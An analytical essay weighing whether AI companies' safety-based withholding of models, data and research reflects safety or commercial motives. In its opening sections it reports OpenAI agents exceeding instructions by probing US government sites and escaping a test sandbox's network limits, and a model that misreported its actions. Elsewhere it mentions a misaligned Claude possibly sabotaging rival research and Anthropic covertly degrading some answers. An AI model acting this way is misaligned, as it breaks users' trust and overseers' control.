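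The second pause began on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today (2026) describes another incident five days earlier, in which an agent bypassed a test environment's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the company considered the incident less serious than earlier ones.

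The newspaper also reports that the pause affected only internal research. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid services for developers kept running, so the pause did not immediately cost OpenAI any sales. It may even have freed some chips for paying customers at a time when OpenAI was short of them. But OpenAI also said it would abandon the training run in which the incident happened and start a new one. That wastes the computing power already used on the run, so it is better evidence of sincerity than the pause.

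Three days later OpenAI announced that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model did worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and accurately reported what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

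Beaumont called this a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model. The difference hardly affected what OpenAI lost, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Kanchwala reports that OpenAI had expected to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Customers therefore waited 17 to 47 days longer for an improved Astra.

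Customers also had good substitutes while they waited. GPT-6 Astra was still on sale, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol the day after the cancellation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertised the new model as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. OpenAI therefore gave up only the extra revenue that GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned over these models for a few weeks. It also lost some of what it had spent on training, unless it could reuse the work. GPT-6.2 Astra then beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional tasks at less than a third of the cost, as Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

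In return, OpenAI got favourable attention at a useful moment, the day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House. Several scientists welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. One of them, Fazl Barez of Oxford University, called it great news but wanted independent oversight of such decisions. He pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly explained what its two tests measured.

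Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate odd because nobody would expect a carmaker to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison supports OpenAI's decision but makes it weaker evidence of a safety motive, because a carmaker also fixes its brakes to avoid lawsuits and keep its customers. Businesses don't want to pay for an agent that exceeds its authority and then misreports what it did, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold the model.

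The cancellation is therefore weak evidence of a safety motive. OpenAI gave up a few weeks of improved sales, and the product it withheld might have angered its customers. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had refused to sell a model that customers wanted and that worked as they wished, because it could harm other people.

### Anthropic's Model 2 and its bad news

In its risk report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2 that it had no plans to release. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest model in the Claude Mythos series, and scored about 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's own capabilities index, with a wide margin of error. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks but had not gone through all of Anthropic's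 pre-release tests.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Model 2 tells us very little about its motives. Customers might not have paid much more for so small an improvement, and Anthropic saved the cost of preparing the model for sale. Its staff could still use Model 2, and by then Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products. Outsiders lost the chance to use or examine the model. Anthropic could reverse the decision at any time by finishing the tests. Unless the company says it withheld Model 2 for safety, there is no safety claim to judge.

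The same report disclosed a failure that Anthropic had more reason to hide. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the records that would have revealed the problem.

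Anthropic then had a model search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Most of the remaining 440 came from people Anthropic had asked to attack the model as a test. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the deliberate attacks. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. It also corrected its February report's rating of the risk from its models from "very low" to "low".

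The disclosure somewhat damaged Anthropic's reputation, and the company can't take the information back. Few outsiders could have discovered the failure. Anthropic said it published partly so that other developers would check for the same gap, and The Next Web found no rival that had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Embarrassment is a strong motive for secrecy, so publishing such a failure is fairly good evidence that something outweighed the embarrassment.

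Anthropic's motive may not have been safety. California's AI law forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so Anthropic's lawyers may have wanted to correct the February verdict. Anthropic was also three months from selling shares to the public, and companies about to do so have good reason to disclose bad news early, because investors can sue over concealed risks. People may also more readily believe reassurances from a company known for admitting its mistakes.

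A company can also choose which embarrassing facts to publish. Anthropic asked an instance of Mythos 5 to compare the draft with internal documents and messages, and published its criticisms. One was that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about whether its models were safe, although it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. It deserves credit for publishing this one, but readers still don't know what happened. If the redacted incident was worse for Anthropic than the failed filters, the disclosures look less generous. An outside evaluator who has seen it could say whether it was worse without describing it.

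### Customers that Anthropic turned away

Refusing a customer is usually a clearer sacrifice than withholding a model, because the company already has the product and somebody is offering to pay for it.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies majority-owned by firms from China and other countries where it did not offer its services, wherever those companies were based. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, later put the figure at "several hundred million". Anthropic's sales were then running at about $5 billion a year, so the loss was noticeable.

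Anthropic said the Chinese government could force the companies it banned to share data or help Chinese intelligence services, and that these companies could use distillation to build competing models. The second reason is at least partly commercial. The ban may have prevented some copying, though in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The ban also suited Anthropic's efforts to win the trust of officials in Washington. Anthropic could lift it by changing its terms of service, although some of the lost customers would probably not return. A company interested only in money might have imposed the same ban if it expected copying to cost it more than the lost sales.

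Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, is harder to explain by commercial motives. Patell and Guest note that the department had given awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Early in 2026 it demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

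On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk. The measures threatened its sales to the government and to defence contractors. Anthropic sued, and its executives told the court that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

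Even if the department had paid the full $200 million in one year, the award would have been about 1.4% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which was roughly $14 billion at the time. The threat to the rest of its business was much larger, and officials had made it before Anthropic gave its final answer. Anthropic could have ended the dispute by accepting the department's terms, but it could not cancel the government's retaliation on its own. The dispute also hurt the agencies and contractors that relied on Claude.

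Anthropic gained something from refusing. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and employees of rival companies publicly supported Anthropic's position. Anthropic may also have expected the government to back down, and so expected to lose less than it risked. Its break with the government was also temporary, since it signed the White House accord that September. Even so, new subscribers at $20 a month would not have made up for losing a large part of its business customers, so the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic would risk a lot of money for limits it had set.

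OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of the break and said its contract included protections against the same two uses. The agreement is therefore not evidence that OpenAI cared less about preventing those uses, unless its protections turn out to be weaker.

The dispute was about what customers may do with a model, not secrecy, so it should only moderately raise a judge's starting odds that Anthropic is sincere when it says it withheld something for safety. A company can keep its limits on surveillance and still hide a training method from its competitors.

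### Promises that companies later weakened

Companies publicise their sacrifices, so anyone who looks only at those will get too favourable a picture of their motives. The natural comparison is with safety commitments they have abandoned or loosened.

| Company | What it had committed to | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In 2023, giving a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling very capable AI | Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received that much, and OpenAI dissolved the team |
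| OpenAI | Fixed safeguards for models above certain danger levels | In April 2025 it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Google | In 2018, not building AI for weapons | It removed the pledge in February 2025 |
| Anthropic | In 2023, pausing training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models | It dropped the promise to pause on its own in February 2026 |
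| Anthropic | Stricter measures once a model could "significantly help" people make novel weapons | By August 2026 the trigger was a model that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |

Anthropic's promise to pause was central to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and many people had seen it as the main sign that the company differed from its rivals. The new policy narrowed that promise, so that Anthropic would consider a delay only when it led the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. Anthropic also committed to publishing regular risk reports, and without that commitment the failed filters might have stayed secret.

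Withdrawing the promise gave Anthropic the freedom to keep training, which was worth far more than the sales it gave up in China. Anthropic drew some criticism, but the people who had relied on the promise, such as employees who joined because of it, lost the most. The company could restore the promise, but it would be worth less because people now know that Anthropic can withdraw it without losing many customers or investors.

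A promise that ties a company's hands is a costly signal only if breaking it would hurt the company. The consequences were mild for all three companies in the table, so new promises of the same kind from any of them should count for little unless a court, a regulator or a contract can enforce them.

The rewritten weapons threshold looks worse because of when Anthropic changed it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now thinks its models may significantly help relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, they might have triggered stricter measures. Anthropic may have had a good technical reason for the change, since "significantly help" is vague enough to include the help a decent textbook gives. But a company can fix a vague threshold years before its models come close to it. If it waits until they reach it, convenience becomes a more likely explanation, and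 outsiders should ask what the stricter measures would have cost.

None of this proves that the original promises were insincere. In 2023 Anthropic had little revenue to lose, and its leaders may have meant what they said. Its situation then changed in both of the ways that Patell and Guest describe: the money at stake grew enormously, and the company's view of what a pause would achieve changed with it. Whether a promise was insincere or just didn't last, what a company gave up three years ago is poor evidence of what drives its decisions now.

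Kaplan's argument also fits either motive. A sincere company might believe that pausing alone would let a less careful company take the lead, and a commercial one would find the same belief convenient. The two would behave differently if rivals agreed to stop as well. The heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, which requires no sacrifice from them while no agreement exists. They could put more at stake by signing a binding commitment now that takes effect once named competitors sign it too, with inspectors to check how each company uses its chips. Competition law may prevent this, but a company could at least publish the terms it would accept.

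## Whether safety reasons appear only where profits are at stake

To check whether a company cites safety only when caution also makes money, someone can collect many of its everyday decisions about what to publish, block or keep to itself. These decisions are less dramatic than the sacrifices and broken promises that companies and their critics choose to talk about, but there are far more of them.

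### What a long record can reveal

The judge lists as many of one company's decisions as possible. For each one, the judge records how dangerous the company thought disclosure would be, how much secrecy was worth to it, what reason it gave, and whether it withheld the item. The table uses invented numbers for 50 decisions.

| | Withheld when secrecy was valuable | Withheld when it was not |
|---|---|---|
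| **Dangerous** | 18 of 20 (90%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| **Harmless** | 9 of 10 (90%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |

The company withheld whatever was worth money, and among items of similar value, danger made no difference. Overall, it withheld 19 of its 24 dangerous items (79%) and 13 of its 26 harmless ones (50%), but this difference is not evidence of caution, because most of the dangerous items were also valuable.

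Danger and value overlap in real companies too, because criminals and customers often want the same ability. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems and a thief break into them. A real list will therefore contain few dangerous items that are worth nothing, and the judge's conclusion depends heavily on those few. If the company in the example had withheld three of its four such items instead of one, it would have withheld 75% of the dangerous but worthless items and 25% of the harmless ones, and the judge would instead conclude that danger mattered.

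Whether the company misled anyone depends on the reasons it gave. If it said it withheld the nine valuable but harmless items to stay ahead of competitors, it was secretive but honest. If it cited safety, it probably used safety as a pretext nine times, or once if a single policy covered all nine.

Outsiders can fill in only part of such a list because they never hear of some secrets. Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a useful first case because it involved several decisions at once, and Anthropic gave a safety reason for each.

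### Fable 5's hidden limits

Fable 5, the general-release version of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, came with filters for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. When a filter catches a request in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice.

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of limit in one paragraph of Fable's 319-page system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. If a user asked for help building a frontier model, Fable would give a worse answer, and Anthropic would not tell the user. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or slightly retraining the model. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* reproduces the paragraph.

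Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) that it feared speeding up other developers whose systems would be as risky as its own, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It said it was unsure how severe this risk was, and that its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude. In one section heading, it calls the limits "competitive use safeguards". The phrase may refer only to that clause in the terms, but it suggests that people at Anthropic saw the limits partly as protection against competitors.

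The reaction was furious, including from people who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. Goldman (2026) collected several objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it greatly strengthened the argument that labs had hyped AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, thought it would also hurt medical research, because work on cancer or Alzheimer's disease now often involves AI research.

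Other critics doubted that the filters were as narrow as Anthropic claimed. The research firm SemiAnalysis complained that the filters were already catching its work on running models efficiently, rather than training them (Futurism). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a worry that academics could no longer measure the model's abilities reliably, since they wouldn't know when it was performing below its full ability.

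Within two days, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that these requests would also go visibly to Opus 4.8. The revised system card no longer contains the 0.03% estimate.

The limit and its concealment need separate explanations. Danger doesn't explain the concealment well, because Anthropic was open about its filters for hacking and biological weapons, where misuse could kill people. Requests about a virus can also be reworded after a visible refusal until one gets through. Concealment works better against a competitor, who might waste weeks on poor advice instead of switching to another company's model. Anthropic may have wanted that effect for safety reasons, if it thought the competitor was reckless.

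Concealment also created a safety risk. In the same system card, Anthropic considered the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. Those developers would find real sabotage harder to recognise if Anthropic was deliberately making Claude's answers worse.

The limit itself is easier to defend, and Anthropic kept it. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still used its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while power became more concentrated. That is a good argument against the claim that the limit slows AI down. But Anthropic said it mainly feared developers with worse safeguards, and a company that sincerely held that fear could restrict others while continuing its own research.

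Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the motive might be partly competitive and partly about safety, and he considered either reason legitimate. Simon Willison, a software developer, wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals (Willison (2026)). *Behold Mythos!*, in the newsletter The Batch, compared the limit to Microsoft forbidding people to write competing programs on Windows.

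The exemptions a company grants can help show whether its motive is safety or profit. Anthropic lifts its hacking filters for vetted defenders and has announced a similar programme for biologists. Offering full access to a competitor with equally good safeguards would fit its stated reason and hurt it commercially. A ban on every competitor, however careful, fits a commercial motive better.

### Distillation and the value of a copy

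Anthropic also uses filters to stop people from distilling Fable. Four months earlier, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it had accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude. It warned that copies were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and that foreign governments could use them for hacking, surveillance and disinformation. In the same post, it acknowledged that distillation gives competitors powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and cost.

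Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. The three companies mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, coding and use of software tools, the same abilities that customers pay for. DeepSeek also used Claude to write censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects, an aim that had little to do with weapons or sales.

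Anthropic has little prospect of protecting its models in court. LawAI argues that copyright doesn't cover what distillation copies and that patents are a poor fit. Anthropic therefore has a strong commercial reason to rely on technical barriers, and it had even more reason with Fable, which cost twice as much as the Opus models (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*).

Anthropic tested its defences by training other models on records of Claude's work, with and without the protection. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026) reports that the protection clearly reduced what these models learned about coding and hacking, but that the results for biology were mixed. A defence designed only to stop dangerous copies would ideally do best on biology and hacking. But a method can work unevenly for technical reasons, so the results don't show what Anthropic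 was aiming for.

Companies have both safety and commercial reasons to block distillation, so blocking it is among the kinds of secrecy that reveal least about motive. A company motivated by safety would worry much less about a copier that could prove it would keep the safeguards, while one motivated by profit would object to any copier that might take its customers. Anthropic's terms forbid building competing models in general. This somewhat favours the commercial explanation, although a general rule is also easier to enforce than one with exceptions for careful competitors.

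### Thirty days of customers' data

Before Fable, Anthropic let some business customers use Claude under "zero data retention", which meant it kept no record of their prompts or the answers. With Fable and Mythos 5, it began to require 30-day retention. This policy concerns customers' information rather than Anthropic's own secrets, but it belongs in the list because Anthropic again gave safety as the reason.

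Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a specific reason for storing conversations: some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one gets through, and a filter that checks each request without storing it would miss the pattern. Staff can read the stored conversations only through a controlled process, for example after an automatic system flags one, and every access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter.

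In its August risk report, Anthropic predicted that customers would dislike its data-logging rule, and wrote that this posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. It still called the logs "essential" for detecting sophisticated attacks. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quoted the passage on 19 August and reported that OpenAI was testing an alternative. OpenAI would look for patterns across conversations but receive only a narrow warning signal, and customers could keep the data themselves.

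Two weeks later Anthropic softened its rule. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, hospitals and law firms had been unable to use Fable with confidential material, and that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of the model. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's software still searches them for misuse but sends any warnings to the customer. That helps a bank whose passwords somebody has stolen, but it would do little good if the customer were planning an attack, so the arrangement makes sense only for customers Anthropic trusts.

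The new system was not ready in September, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with no retention until it was. For those customers, it gave up a protection it had called essential less than three weeks before. Losing them to OpenAI is the more natural explanation for the change. Anthropic may have judged that large, well-known companies were unlikely to attack anyone, but it already knew who they were when it imposed the rule on them in June. It has kept 30 days as the default for everyone else.

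The episode counts against the idea that Anthropic cites safety only when doing so is profitable, because the company adopted a rule that it expected would lose it customers. It also suggests that Anthropic was willing to lose customers only up to a point, which it reached in under three months.

### Ben Thompson's explanation

Ben Thompson of Stratechery thinks that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say about safety and that this makes them more effective in business. In his account of the company's commercial position, developers of free models, mostly Chinese, soon copy whatever the leading labs produce, so a lab that only sells access to a model will struggle to recover its costs. It needs to deal directly with users, replace the software they work with and collect data about how they use it.

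Thompson thinks labs sell subscriptions at a heavy loss partly to obtain such data. He cites an estimate that a $200 plan buys $8,000 worth of Claude's output. On his account, Fable's launch served all of these needs. The retention rule gave Anthropic valuable records, and the limits on model-building held competitors back. Anthropic described both as safety measures. Thompson calls the fit between its leaders' principles and their profits "the most beautiful coincidence in the world", and he believes they sincerely saw the measures that way.

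He compares Anthropic to Apple, which has long presented self-serving decisions as good for its users, and has often been right. He finds the same habit more frightening in a company that wants to build superintelligence, because people who are sure of their own good intentions can justify almost anything.

Thompson accepts that Anthropic's beliefs drive its decisions, so he is not accusing it of pretext. He is suggesting that the company's interests influence which beliefs it comes to hold. This is hard to test, because if a safety measure makes money, it fits the theory, and if it loses money, Thompson can say Anthropic was seeking power instead. He interprets its quarrel with the Department of War over surveillance and autonomous weapons as an attempt to gain power.

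But Thompson also predicted that Anthropic would start using the retained data unless the retention rule drove away many customers, and he could imagine safety becoming the reason for training on it. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without permission and never will. Storing the records with customers also makes that promise harder to break. This doesn't refute Thompson, because his prediction depended on customers accepting the rule, and they resisted. If Anthropic trained on the data of customers who still have to accept 30 days' retention, that would strongly support him, especially if it cited safety as the reason.

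He also predicted that Anthropic would restrict outside developers' access to its models in the name of safety, while steering users towards its own products. If Anthropic instead gave outside developers the same models as its own apps over a sustained period, that would count against his prediction.

A list of Anthropic's decisions gives a rougher test. The judgements in the middle columns are open to argument.

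| Decision | Could it protect people? | Effect on Anthropic's business | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting help with model-building | Perhaps, if it slows careless developers | Hinders competitors | Anthropic made the limit visible but kept it |
| Blocking distillation | Perhaps, since copies may lack safeguards | Protects its best product | Anthropic was still developing the defences in August |
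| Blocking most advanced biology | Yes | Frustrated scientists, but allowed an earlier launch | Anthropic narrowed the filter |
| Keeping business data for 30 days | Yes | Put off banks, hospitals and law firms | Anthropic exempted eligible customers |
| Withholding methods for attacking encryption | Yes | Little | The methods remain secret |

The last row is evidence against the claim that Anthropic cites safety only where money is at stake, although officials may have asked for that secrecy. The biology filter is a mixed case because it annoyed some customers but also let Anthropic start selling sooner. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it started with a very broad filter because waiting for a precise one would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

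Thompson could point out that Anthropic loosened the two measures that bothered paying customers and kept the two that hinder competitors. A less cynical explanation is that customers complain and help design something better, whereas nobody at Anthropic is trying to help a company copy Claude. A judge could test these explanations by looking for a safety measure that customers hate and that has no painless substitute. If Anthropic kept such a measure for a year or more while competitors offered the same service without it, that would seriously weaken Thompson's theory.

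Anthropic gave commercial reasons for some of the redactions in its *2025 pilot risk report*, so it doesn't always cite safety when it withholds information.

### The reasons OpenAI, Google and Meta gave

OpenAI also cited competition, along with safety and user experience, when it hid the reasoning of its model o1 in September 2024. On safety, OpenAI said it wanted to read the reasoning for signs of manipulation, which works only if the model reasons freely. It therefore did not want to train the reasoning to be polite or follow its policies, but untrained reasoning might contain things that users shouldn't see.

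In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model that showed users all of its reasoning. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, told Reddit users that OpenAI would show more of its models' reasoning, but that showing all of it would lead to competitive distillation, in which rivals train their own models on the output. A week later, OpenAI began giving more detailed summaries of the reasoning.

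In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss, with their raw reasoning visible. It warned developers not to show the reasoning to their users unfiltered because it might contain harmful material. In the same week it launched its main product, GPT-5, and gave customers only summaries of the reasoning. The risk of users seeing harmful material was similar, but OpenAI had much more to lose if somebody copied GPT-5. Commercial value therefore explains the difference better than danger does, although a stronger model's reasoning might also teach a copier more dangerous skills.

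Similarly, Anthropic showed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then with Claude 4 that May began showing summaries in place of longer reasoning. It now describes the summaries as a defence against distillation.

Google was more open about its commercial reasons, at least internally. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, had told staff in February to hold back research papers until the company had turned the work into products. By February, ChatGPT had been out for about three months. It relied on the transformer, a design that Google researchers had published in 2017.

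In January 2023, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave TIME a reason for secrecy that mixed safety and commercial motives. He said the field had to start thinking about "freeloaders" who read others' research without contributing any, and that these included nation states. A state might use the research for weapons or just to help its own companies.

The six-month embargo on strategic papers that the Financial Times reported in April 2025 continued this policy. One researcher told the newspaper he could not imagine Google publishing the transformer papers now. Staff also said the company had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT for fear that it would look like an attack on a competitor. This case is odd because the paper would have embarrassed OpenAI, not Google. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security flaws and said it published them after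 giving the affected company time to respond. Google DeepMind said its updated policies would still let its researchers publish. The rules are internal, so outsiders can't tell how strictly the company applies them today.

Meta changed its position the most. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a defence of open-weight models, arguing that they were safer than closed ones. He also explained that Meta could afford to give its models away because selling access to them was not its business. A year later, after Meta had spent heavily to recruit researchers for a new superintelligence group, he wrote that it would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

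On a call with investors the same day, he also said that some models were getting too big for most people to run, and that sharing them might mainly help competitors. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the new group's first model, without its weights, but said it hoped to open later versions.

Zuckerberg warned in the spring of 2024 that Meta would stop releasing weights if a change in a model's abilities made release irresponsible. He said this while openness still suited Meta, which is some evidence that the company did not invent the safety concern later. But Meta withheld the weights of its strongest model just as it was trying to catch up with companies that sell theirs, and Zuckerberg himself had given a competitive reason for doing so.

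In all three companies, secrecy increased as the work became both more valuable and more dangerous, so the timing can't separate commercial motives from safety ones. Executives' admissions are more useful. At each company, executives named competition as a reason for secrecy, and they did so more plainly to staff, investors or Reddit users than in the formal announcements. Comparing a company's stated reasons with what it told other audiences can therefore help in judging them.

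### Scores for the whole industry

Two research projects apply the same questions to many companies instead of picking out famous cases. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined promises that 16 companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every item, agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

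The average was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The results varied much more by topic:

| What the researchers looked for | Average score | Could disclosure help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of what the model can do | 100% | Rarely |
| Marking or tracing AI-made images and sound | 92% | Perhaps, if it revealed how to remove the mark |
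| Sharing information with other companies | 56% | No, if the details stay private |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | No |
| Protection of model weights | 17% | Yes, if it is detailed |
| Sharing non-public information with government | 13% | No, if the details stay private |
| Helping the public understand AI | 0% | No |

The 92% is inflated because companies that make no images or sound passed automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. For the protection of model weights, the study gives two figures, 23% in its results section and 17% in its abstract. The individual scores fit the 17%.

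The danger of disclosure explains little of this pattern. Companies scored anywhere from 0% to 100% on disclosing information that would hardly help an attacker. Every company reported its model's abilities, which also advertises the product. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft disclosed the most about how they guard their weights, even though theirs were among the most dangerous to steal, which gave them a good security reason to say little. Some of the 11 companies that scored zero had less to protect, since Meta was giving its weights away and several others were not mainly model developers.

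Wang and colleagues emphasise that a low score doesn't prove a broken promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so a company could have done the work without disclosing it. It might also have lacked permission to reveal what it had shared with a government.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 questions about how they built their main model, what the model can do and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall came from new questions and newly added companies. The companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and the effects of their models once in use. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Elon Musk's xAI and the image company Midjourney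 tied for last with 14.

Ten of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, disclosed none of the information that the index requested about energy, carbon emissions and water. This information would be of little use to criminals and only slightly more useful to competitors, who could estimate roughly how many chips a company ran, and for how long, from the energy used in training. Companies may also have withheld it to avoid embarrassment. Google had announced in August 2025 that a typical text request to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as nine seconds of television, so it was willing to publish an energy figure that made it look good.

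A low total can have different causes. Midjourney's image generator is unlikely to help anyone cause a catastrophe, but Disney and Universal were suing the company for copyright infringement, which gave it a reason not to disclose its training data. IBM sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying, and its models are less capable than the leading ones, so it has less to hide from either competitors or people who might misuse them.

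The index also doesn't record why a company withheld each item. A company that hides its electricity use without explanation is keeping something harmless secret, but it isn't using safety as an excuse.

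## Private records and staff accounts

Private emails and diaries can be franker about competition than what executives tell investors, because the writers often don't expect outsiders to read them. Public claims about safety barely help distinguish the motives, but an insincere executive has less reason to keep up a pretext in private. For example, using invented numbers, if leaders who sincerely feared a release would discuss the danger among themselves with probability 0.7, and leaders using safety as a pretext would do so with probability 0.2, then finding such a discussion would favour sincerity by 3.5 to 1.

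But people may also tailor what they write in private to the colleagues who will read it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a September 2017 message from OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever to Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the other two people negotiating control of a planned for-profit company. "We did not speak our full truth during the negotiation," they wrote, admitting that they had held back serious concerns for fear of losing both men as partners. Similarly, an executive who wants to keep a worried researcher from leaving may express more concern about danger than he feels.

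People also avoid putting things in writing. In December 2018 Altman told Musk he would rather not discuss fundraising or hardware by email, and suggested meeting. So executives may have discussed money even if the company's emails about a decision never mention it.

Another problem is that each side in a lawsuit releases the documents that help it. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's case against OpenAI and described the exhibits as "a partial record selected to support his claims". OpenAI also chose which documents to publish on its website.

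### The 2016 email

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Demis Hassabis of the rival lab DeepMind emailed Musk. He had seen Musk and others praising open-source AI in interviews, and warned that their approach might make the world less safe. He linked to a Slate Star Codex blog essay, *Should AI Be Open?* Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the thread from the trial documents.

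Sutskever answered within an hour. He wrote that the essay was concerned about a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes vastly more capable in a short time. If that happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. As AI got closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

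The email is good evidence that the safety argument was not an excuse invented to protect ChatGPT. OpenAI had nothing to sell in January 2016 and did not launch its first paid product until 2020. Altman had already proposed bylaws in November 2015 that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, and he wanted to mention the rule in researchers' contracts.

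OpenAI did have a competitor, though: Google, which owned DeepMind. In his first email to Musk about the project, in May 2015, Altman argued that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. A lab that wants to beat Google has a reason to keep secrets even if it has no customers.

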